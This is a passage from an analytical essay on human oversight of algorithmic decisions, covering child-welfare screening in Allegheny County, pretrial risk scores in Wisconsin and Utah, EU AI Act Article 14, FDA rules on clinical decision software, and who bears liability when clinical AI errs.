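Data about the tool's accuracy can't settle what w should be. An infinite weight would require the agency to investigate every family in the county, and investigations also frighten children and sometimes separate them from parents who did nothing wrong. A single number is also crude, because the ten missed children may be in very different degrees of danger. But an agency that is content with these 60 cancellations is acting as if w were below 5, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. It would be better for the agency or the legislature to choose a weight openly than for each reviewer to apply her own.

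Even if the total is favourable, the agency still has to explain to the ten children why they should lose so that other people can gain. Someone who thinks that harms to different people don't simply add up may want the agency to look for a way to spare the families without exposing the children.

One way to protect other people is to let reviewers add investigations as well as cancel them. Suppose reviewers also look at the reports that the tool would close, and open 40 more investigations, of which eight are needed and 32 needless. Review now spares a net 18 families a needless investigation and leaves two more children exposed than the tool alone would. Review is worthwhile for any w below 9. Reviewers who may only cancel investigations can help families but can't rescue a child whom the tool missed, while those who may only add investigations have the opposite limitation.

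The word "needed" also hides a difficulty. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score usually estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, which is no evidence that intervening would help. Writing about cash bail, they divide defendants into four groups:

- "Safe" defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail.
- "Preventable" cases would lead to a new arrest only if the judge released the defendant without bail.
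- "Hopeless" cases would lead to a new arrest either way.
- "Backlash" cases would lead to a new arrest only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because a spell in jail cost the defendant his job.

Bail protects the public only when it prevents harm that the defendant would otherwise cause. An accurate risk score would also be high for defendants who would cause harm with or without bail, and low for those who would cause harm only if bail were imposed. Similarly, if a child is in danger but the agency has no help to offer, an investigation burdens the family without protecting anyone. A reviewer trying to protect a third party therefore has to consider what the intervention would change, which a conventional risk score doesn't measure.

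### Hotline workers and a faulty score in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Green treats as an exception to his doubts about human oversight, gives workers on the county's child abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely another report is, and the worker sees the highest score for any of the children. If the removal score is 18 or more, she needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county has thus made it harder to override the tool in the parents' favour, whereas the insurance laws make it harder to reach the decision that the affected person doesn't want.

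A technical fault allowed researchers to see what workers do when the score is wrong. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault caused it to read some facts about families as zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

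The workers did pay attention to the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have put in the top category, and afterwards 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had no more investigators than before. A needless investigation therefore also takes time that could have gone to a different child.

But the workers didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of the time when the screen told them that they needed approval to close a case, and 57% of the time when the fault had caused that warning.

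Workers seem to have been better at protecting children whose scores were too low than at sparing families whose scores were too high, which is preferable if w is large. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the families with an understated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that band. There was no such clear difference for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

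In this study, a score counts as "wrong" if it differs from what the tool would have calculated without the fault, but that calculation could also be mistaken about a family. No one knows how many children were in danger among the families the county never visited. The workers also had unusual advantages. They heard the caller, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned to assess reports before there was a score. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think access to the records was a key reason for the good results.

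The evidence on race comes from two different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. The share of reports that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but the gap between them did not change significantly. A later study, described in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), compared workers' decisions with the tool's recommendations alone. It found that the recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings can be true, because workers may have kept a biased tool from widening the existing gap.

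The data is a likely source of the bias. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) explains that governments hold more records about poor families and communities of colour, so a tool can count more against them. Combining the scores of everyone in a household can also make a family "risky by association", in the words of critics cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*. Workers received so little information about how the tool worked that they made a game of trying to figure it out together.

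A smaller racial gap in investigations doesn't by itself show that children are safer. Workers can narrow the gap by cancelling needless investigations of Black families, which harms nobody, or by cancelling needed ones, which leaves Black children at risk. To tell which happened, researchers would have to know what became of the children in the cases that the workers closed.

### The same risk score in Wisconsin and Utah

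American courts in dozens of places use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone after an arrest. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, such as release on a promise to return or cash bail, money he must deposit to get out.

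*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the method. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the PSA only for even-numbered cases. The judge could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

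*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are interim.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge imposed bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
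| Both favoured bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the PSA slightly more often when they saw it, but they imposed bail in about 25% of cases whether or not they saw it. The PSA recommended bail in about 36%.

Whether the PSA improved judges' decisions is hard to measure, because nobody knows what a defendant who got bail would have done if released without it. The random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose that in each group, 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. If judges who see the PSA release 60 of those 75, they impose needless bail on 15. If judges who don't see it release 58, they impose needless bail on 17. The difference is two, and it would still be two if 80 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble instead of 75. The researchers could therefore estimate whether the PSA changed the amount of needless bail without knowing how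 much there was.

The Dane County study found no significant change in needless bail or in harmful releases. It also estimated a range of outcomes for a court that simply followed the PSA. Such a court would have imposed substantially more needless bail, especially on non-white defendants, with in general no significant difference in harmful releases. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judges. Human judgment in Dane County therefore protected defendants from a strict algorithm, and the study found no clear added harm to the public.

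That conclusion depends on how one weighs the errors, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show. For violent crime, the evidence favours the judges over the PSA alone if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone whom the police then arrest for a violent offence. In the earlier example, this means w has to be below about 3. Many people would say a violent crime is much more than three times as bad as needless bail, and at those weights the data can't show which system is better. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judges only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, which is easier to accept. The evidence didn't favour the PSA alone at any of the weights they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

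A larger trial of the PSA has since covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges there were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Imai and colleagues' raw figures imply that judges who didn't see the PSA imposed cash bail in about 80% of the cases where it recommended release, compared with about 72% for judges who saw it. So the recommendations may have made some judges more lenient, but most of the judges' overrides still went against the defendant.

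One possible reason is that judges in Utah make this first decision from papers, without a hearing. They have the charges, the police officer's account and whatever criminal record they look up, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer can add anything. The counties also use their own formulas to turn the PSA's ratings into recommendations, so the comparison with Wisconsin is imperfect. Still, it shows that when a judge makes the final decision, the result can be either more lenient or harsher than the algorithm's recommendation. A legislature that wants review to protect the public, or defendants, can't assume that judges will change the recommendations in the direction it intends.

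### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include most clinical AI and many systems in policing, credit and employment. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article doesn't limit these to risks to the person decided about. The requirement can therefore cover a patient whose scan the software reads, the next patient in the queue, and a child whose parent the software assesses.

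The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, the article on healthcare facilities discussed earlier, explains that national authorities will enforce such duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

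A patient can't demand a reviewer under Article 14, and she can't release the hospital from its duty by saying that she trusts the software. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives the affected person rights of her own. Article 14's approach suits a rule that also protects third parties, but it gives little direct help to a patient who suspects a mistake. She can still complain to the authority or ask the hospital to explain the AI's part in certain decisions.

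For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough if that suits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on street cameras with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

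Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If two officers judge independently and both must agree, they will confirm only 16% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. The rule protects people who resemble a suspect, but it also leaves more wanted people unidentified, and some may go on to harm others. If the second officer knows what the first one decided, she will probably agree more often, which weakens the protection for innocent people. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, so their independence isn't guaranteed.

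EU or national lawmakers can also drop the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the London police's overconfidence in their facial recognition matches is a good reason to want a second opinion.

None of these duties applies yet. *The EU AI Act* still gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as biometrics and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028.

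### Harms that no single case reveals

The *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarised for the health network HIFA, gives three reasons why a human in the loop fails to protect patients. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the software properly. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale. And a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, is likely to miss some harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

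The last two reasons would apply even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Suppose software misses a disease in 10% of the men who have it and 20% of the women. A doctor who sees 20 women with the disease in a year can expect the software to miss four of them. But even if the true rate for women were 10%, she would see four or more misses in about one year out of eight by chance alone. This optimistically assumes that she recognises every miss. A hospital group with 2,000 such patients would expect 400 misses at the 20% rate and 200 at the 10% rate, and would almost certainly notice the difference if it counted them.

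Harms to overlapping groups are even harder to see. If the software misses the disease in 15% of Black women and white men but only 5% of Black men and white women, and the four groups are equal in size, the rate is 10% for women, for men, for Black patients and for white patients. Comparing patients by sex or by race alone would show no difference. The hospital has to look at Black women specifically to find the problem. It will then have fewer cases, so it will need to collect data for longer or get more from other hospitals.

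Software can also get worse after a hospital starts using it, as patients, equipment and working practices change. Few physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI was failing, and this gradual decline, called drift, is usually slower, which should make it harder to notice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the software once it was in use. Some may have had one without reporting it, so this is only modest evidence that hospitals neglect the problem.

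Review can also wear away the skill it depends on. A radiologist who mostly confirms the software's findings gets less practice at finding things herself. Each of today's patients may be better off with the software's help, while later patients depend on doctors less able to catch its errors or to manage when it breaks down. De-Arteaga and her colleagues raise a similar worry about Allegheny, where it is unclear whether workers who never did the job without a score will correct the score's errors as well as their predecessors did. A hospital could have its doctors read some scans unaided to keep in practice. If they are less accurate that way, today's patients bear a small risk for the benefit of later ones.

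Compulsory review can harm third parties by using up clinicians' time. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that in many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that rules requiring a human to be constantly available are unrealistic and may even increase risk. If a clinic's only doctor has to spend five minutes checking the software's advice for each of 100 patients, the checking alone takes more than eight hours. The patients she never reaches would have been better off if the rule had let the software handle the simple cases.

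### Auditing the results as a whole

An audit of aggregate results compares many decisions with what happened afterwards, across groups of people and over time. It can reveal unequal error rates and drift, which reviewers handling one case at a time are bound to miss. It also covers decisions that nobody complains about, such as a needless prescription or a neglect report that an agency wrongly closed.

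However, the law professor Talia Gillis objects in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* that regulators require a human to make the final decision but often test the algorithm as if it decided alone. Canada's directive on automated decisions calls for bias tests of the automated system. Gillis and two colleagues show with a formal model that an algorithm's design can have different effects when a person uses its output. Leaving race out of an algorithm may fail to reduce disparities, or even increase them, if the person who decides is biased. This might happen if a prejudiced official fills in whatever the algorithm leaves out with her own assumptions. Gillis therefore wants regulators to monitor the decisions that people and algorithms reach together. In Dane County, for example, an audit of the PSA alone would have found much more needless bail than defendants actually faced.

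Auditors also need to know about the cases in which an agency did not act. A child protection agency learns whether an investigation was needed only if it carries one out. It could investigate a random sample of the reports it would otherwise close, but that would burden innocent families for the sake of other people's children. A second team could instead reread the files, or the agency could later check hospital records for injuries to the children. Both methods would be less intrusive but would miss some cases. A court or agency that is unsure whether a tool helps can show staff the tool's score in a random half of cases, as Dane County did. A human still decides every case, and the comparison measures the tool's effect on real decisions.

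An audit does little good unless someone can act on it. In work summarised by Duke University's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen want hospitals to plan human oversight from the purchase of a system to its withdrawal, instead of relying on individual clinicians to stay vigilant. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, proposing community-owned oversight bodies with the authority to suspend a harmful system. They also want clinicians to treat AI as one input among several when they deliberate. A community body could notice harms that a hospital does not want to find. But in child protection, it would need someone to speak for young children, who can't attend its meetings as their parents can.

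Auditing can't fully replace case-by-case review, because it comes too late for the people whose cases reveal the problem. An auditor can discover that a tool underestimates the danger to babies, but only a worker who hears the caller describe a baby's injuries can send someone to the house that day. For the agency with 300 recommended investigations, the most useful audit would report the 50 spared families and the ten exposed children separately, by year and group, so that the public could judge whether the agency was giving the children enough weight.

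## Review and the assignment of blame

An audit can improve later decisions, but it does little for someone harmed by an earlier decision. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the patient will want to know how it happened. He may want whoever made the mistake to face consequences, and he may need money for treatment and lost wages. Software cannot be disciplined or compensate him. A doctor who approved its output can explain what she saw and why she agreed, a licensing board can discipline her, and her insurer can pay the patient.

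This reason for human review holds even if the doctor adds nothing to the software's accuracy at finding tumours, because the patient still has someone to complain to. But it is hard to justify punishing the doctor for an error she had no real chance of catching.

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds physicians "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The policy isn't binding, but according to JD Supra the federation represents 71 boards, which license American physicians and have the authority to regulate those who use AI.

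Under the policy, a physician who follows the software's recommendation must be ready to give her own reasons. Following it without reasons of her own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If she departs from the recommendation, she should document why and be prepared to defend herself if the patient does badly. Even if the algorithm is too complex for anyone to understand, she must offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output, which she may not be able to do honestly. Ashoo points out that a language model's explanation of its recommendation is also generated by the model and may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

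The FSMB also wants hospitals and insurers to give physicians performance reports on the tools they select, and wants software developers to let boards audit their products. But the boards have power only over people with a licence, so they can discipline a physician who relied on a bad tool but not the company that sold it. Such bodies can be expected to make physicians responsible, so their doing so is weak evidence that physicians are best able to prevent the harm.

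### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to reduce harm to the people inside, but here the human protects the system. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a faulty system can stay in use as a result.

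In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes, and she hadn't had to intervene. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers hadn't programmed it to recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk, and it spent 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Criminal liability fell on the employee and not on Uber.

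The employee bore some of the blame. She had been looking down for six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have braked without a warning. But Uber had asked her to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake for long periods without touching either, and investigators found the company's safety culture poor. Prosecuting her gave Uber little reason to change the job or the culture.

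Reviewers can be blamed even when they find the error. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, an article on Substack, describes a healthy Londoner in his twenties whose medical record wrongly listed diabetes and probable heart disease. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI tool had invented the diagnoses, along with a list of medicines and a hospital in "Health City". A staff member noticed problems when checking the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. An NHS representative called it "a one-off case of human error". That is true of the last step, but it doesn't explain why the software made up a patient history or why the practice's system let someone save an uncorrected draft so easily.

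### Two ways to be wrong about a thyroid nodule

A doctor can face some risk of blame whichever way she decides. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule, or lump, to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She can accept the output and order a needle biopsy, or override it.

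| Her decision | If the nodule is harmless | If the nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's output | The patient has a needless biopsy, with its cost, worry and small risk; few people would blame the doctor | The patient gets an early diagnosis, and perhaps treatment for a cancer that would never have hurt him |
| Override it | The patient avoids the biopsy; the doctor spends time documenting and explaining her decision | The patient gets a late diagnosis; the doctor may be liable for the delay |

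The developer pays nothing in any of these outcomes, though its reputation may suffer. The patient or his insurer pays for a false alarm. A missed cancer is the worst outcome for the patient. It is also the only one that seriously threatens the doctor, and the software's warning would be in the records if the patient sued.

This gives her a reason to order biopsies that patients don't need. Suppose that for the patient, a late cancer diagnosis is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy. The biopsy is then worth having if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A needless biopsy does the doctor almost no harm, but a lawsuit over a missed cancer could be very damaging. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad for her as a needless biopsy, she is better off ordering one whenever the chance is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. When the chance is between 1% and 9%, she protects herself by ordering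 a biopsy that isn't worth having for the patient.

Thyroid nodules make this worse because most are harmless. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% are malignant, and that most of those are small, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival. The figure covers nodules in general, so one that an accurate tool flags as suspicious may be more likely to be malignant. But even a correct flag will often lead to treatment that doesn't lengthen the patient's life.

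If the doctor is wrong about the cyst, her fear of a lawsuit might save the patient. Liability for missed cancers is useful if doctors would otherwise dismiss warnings too readily. But it pushes them towards the software's answer even if the software is bad, at least when the software recommends doing more. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who become the "final guarantors" of systems whose errors they can't reliably detect while also caring for patients.

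### How a reviewer can keep software outside device regulation

In the United States, the prospect of a doctor's review can also exempt the developer from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and often examines them before they go on sale. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that helps professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

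- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and not directly to a patient.
- Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

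The fourth condition makes the reviewer's ability to check the software part of the case for not regulating it. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), says the developer should tell the reviewer in plain language what information the software uses, how it works, what data it was built on and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the reviewer would have no time to check it and automation bias grows under time pressure. A program that estimates long-term risk of heart disease may therefore escape regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is still regulated as a device.

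In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's records and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics but doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses or which facts most influenced a recommendation. The FDA counts the program as a device because a doctor can't review the basis of its advice. On this reasoning, the developer could take the program outside regulation by explaining it better, without making it more accurate.

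The FDA's test is whether the software is meant to let a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital may give her only two minutes per patient, which may be too little time for that review even with better explanations. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the recommendations in practice. If they can't, the FDA has left the software unregulated because of a check that doesn't happen, and a patient who is harmed will probably blame the doctor who was supposed to do it.

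The FDA interprets the third condition to exclude software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction instead of a list of options. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, and it now says it won't enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Health Law Advisor notes that the new guidance loosens some positions the FDA had defended only a year earlier. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects more products to reach the market without prior review. Doctors may also find it easier to accept a single answer without thinking, since they don't have to choose from a list.

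The thyroid tool does not qualify for the exclusion because it analyses an ultrasound image. It remains a device however carefully the endocrinologist checks its output, and the guidance specifically mentions software that measures a suspected nodule. A program that only read her written report and recommended the next step could qualify.

Without FDA review, the hospital and its staff may be the only safeguard. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA hadn't cleared the model, and in an outside evaluation it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Under the current guidance, software that detects sepsis and sends an alert counts as a device.

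Regulated developers can also gain from promising that a clinician will check their product's output. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that manufacturers use this promise to pass risk to users and keep their products in a lower-risk device class. They often leave unclear whether the clinician should rely on the output or judge the case herself first, which makes it easier to blame her afterwards. Hardian, a consultancy with manufacturers among its clients, thinks manufacturers should sometimes claim that clinicians can rely on a product directly, and produce the stronger evidence this requires. One client's software already reports normal chest X-rays by itself while people audit a sample.

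### A formal analysis of the human in the loop

Whether a reviewer deserves blame depends partly on what the system let her change. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this precise using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the human reviewer is the oracle. A question to her is a "real query" if her answer can affect which results are still possible. If she can only stop the program without a result, the question isn't a real query.

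They distinguish three arrangements, which the truck driver's request for a scan can illustrate.

| Arrangement | What the human can do | Mathematical equivalent | The driver's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Answer no real queries; let the program finish or stop it | A total function, whose result depends only on the input | The doctor can block a refusal but can't approve the scan |
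| Endpoint action | Answer one real query at the end, which settles the result | A many-one reduction | The software summarises the file and the doctor approves or refuses |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real queries, perhaps without a fixed limit | A Turing reduction | The software asks about the driver's job and symptoms, revises its assessment and asks again |

A "reduction" here means using answers to one problem to solve another. In a many-one reduction, the program asks one question and must return the answer it gets, while in a Turing reduction it may ask repeatedly and calculate between questions. The difference also matters in practice. A developer could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice from a list of every combination of answers, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries, or more than a million.

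The classification describes the reviewer's power, not how well she uses it. A doctor who answers a real query by tossing a coin has still answered it. Chiodo and colleagues therefore list five places where an arrangement can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and human, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. A person who can only stop the machine may get tired or lack the courage to intervene. An endpoint reviewer has only one chance, which a confusing screen or a short deadline can ruin. When the human and machine interact repeatedly, fatigue and biases can build up, and it may become unclear who is supposed to do what.

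The researchers find failures of all five kinds in the Uber case, including the law's failure to hold the company accountable. The categories began in ethics consultations with startups, and the researchers later compared them with published work. The categories give an investigator a good checklist, but they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs or how much blame it deserves.

One claim is that making a result easier to explain unavoidably makes responsibility for it harder to assign. In an endpoint arrangement, responsibility looks simple because the doctor chose to use the software and then chose to accept its answer, but everything the software did in between is one large black box. When the software questions the doctor repeatedly along the way, it breaks that box into smaller ones and reveals more about what influenced the result, but it also mixes her contributions with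 its own. If her third answer changed the software's fourth question, and her next answer was wrong, even a complete record may not show whose mistake caused the harm.

This tendency is plausible, but Chiodo and colleagues argue for it informally and do not prove it. Investigators could sometimes rerun the software with one answer changed to see whether the result would have been different, but they couldn't be sure how the doctor would have answered the new questions that followed. An endpoint arrangement also makes it easy to identify who signed, but that person may not have been able to prevent the error. To judge fairly who could have prevented it, a court may need the explanation that a more involved arrangement provides.

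Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed asbestos dust at several firms, and nobody could tell which exposure made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Exposure has no obvious equivalent when the parties are a doctor and a program. The method can also leave victims without full compensation if one employer has gone bankrupt. Parliament soon changed the rule so that mesothelioma victims could claim the full amount from any responsible employer.

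### Who should answer for the harm

There are good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. A doctor has a duty to the patient that the developer, who will never meet him, does not. She can also examine him and ask questions. The Federation of State Medical Boards regards failing to apply human judgment to an AI's output as a breach of professional duty. Responsibility also gives her a reason to check the output. If a careful check takes five minutes and finds a mistake in one case out of 50, a busy doctor who would never have to answer for the mistake may be tempted to skip the check.

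The patient also knows who his doctor is, whereas proving that software was at fault can take years. *When medical AI reaches court* (the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, in Arabic) reports on lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery that supplies the brain. One alleges that the system gave the surgeon inaccurate positions. The maker, Acclarent, denies the allegations, and its owner says no evidence connects the AI with the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's attempt to withhold parts of documents in one lawsuit. More than three years after the later operation, no court has decided what caused the strokes.

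But making the doctor liable prevents only the errors she could have caught, and reviewers miss many errors even when they try. Nicholson Price, the Michigan law professor, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that giving the doctor final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". If developers and hospitals know she will take the blame, they also have less reason to prevent errors.

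According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, wants to place responsibility with whoever is best able to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Who that is depends on the error. If software misreads images from a common type of scanner, the developer can fix the problem for every hospital at once. If a hospital buys a tool that doesn't suit its patients or gives reviewers too little time, the hospital is best placed to correct that. If a doctor ignores a patient's remark about new symptoms, the doctor was best placed to prevent the error.

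Developers can be held responsible through product liability, among other ways, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Cognizant notes that companies that put AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Patients don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they generally still have to show that a defect harmed them. Liability could lead developers to withhold useful software, or to print "a clinician must verify every output" on the label and blame the clinician for any harm. Courts would then have to consider whether clinicians could realistically follow that instruction.

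A contract can change who pays after a court assigns liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework of October 2026 divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a hospital might promise to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so the hospital would pay even if the patient won against the vendor. A large hospital group may be able to refuse the clause, but a small clinic probably can't.

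Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that healthcare providers are still the liable party in most American states when they use AI. He described a "standoff" between health systems and AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which can act with less supervision. He also said Utah was considering shared liability, and a company testing AI prescription renewals there has bought malpractice insurance.

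The rule for sharing liability can determine how much of an award the patient collects. Suppose a court awards him $1 million and finds the doctor 10% responsible, the hospital 40% and the developer 50%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, he gets $500,000. If he can claim the full amount from any of them, the hospital pays him $1 million and bears the risk that it can't recover the developer's half. This rule also gives the hospital a reason to buy software from solvent, insured companies.

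Insurance can separate compensation from blame. New Zealand's public scheme compensates patients for injuries from treatment without requiring them to prove fault. A similar scheme for AI would spare patients from having to find out whether a doctor or a program caused the harm. It wouldn't explain what happened or give anyone a reason to be more careful unless it also investigated errors and charged more to developers and hospitals with poor records.

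### The professions' interest in review

Physicians have a stake in both authority and liability. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine decisions without a physician's oversight. They may well be right about safety, but mandatory review also protects their jobs and status. Those who want less human involvement have interests too. EMARKETER cites three authors who argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen care; one is a venture capitalist and another runs a health technology company.

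At the same time, doctors want a shield from liability for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). This can be consistent with their claim to final authority. A pilot has authority over a flight but isn't liable for a hidden crack in the wing. Shielding doctors from liability for defects that no reasonable physician could detect would be fair if the patient could recover damages from the developer or the hospital instead. A broader shield would let physicians keep the power to overrule the software without being liable for how they use it.

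The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) insists that boards keep the power to discipline physicians who misuse AI. It also advises them to examine how state law defines the practice of medicine, so that they can continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise". If legislators extended the boards' power to AI systems that treat patients, a board could act against the system itself and would no longer need a physician's signature to hold someone responsible.

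## Consent to a machine decision, and refusal of one

If a licensing board could discipline software directly, patients would have one less reason to want a doctor's signature. Some would gladly do without it now. Suppose the truck driver's prescription for high blood pressure pills has run out. Software can renew it tonight for a few dollars, but his doctor has no free appointment for three weeks. He may accept that she would check more carefully and still prefer to get his pills tonight.

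The argument for letting him skip the doctor has four steps:

1. If a protection exists only for one person's sake, that person may give it up, as long as he is competent, understands what he is giving up and chooses freely.
2. Some human review exists only for the sake of the affected person.
3. So a competent, informed and free person may waive that review.
4. A rule that imposes the review on him anyway must either protect somebody else or be defended as paternalism.

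On this argument, if he waives the review, he can't complain that nobody did it, but no company has to offer him an unreviewed decision. He could waive the review and keep the right to ask for a human afterwards, as people who consent under the GDPR do.

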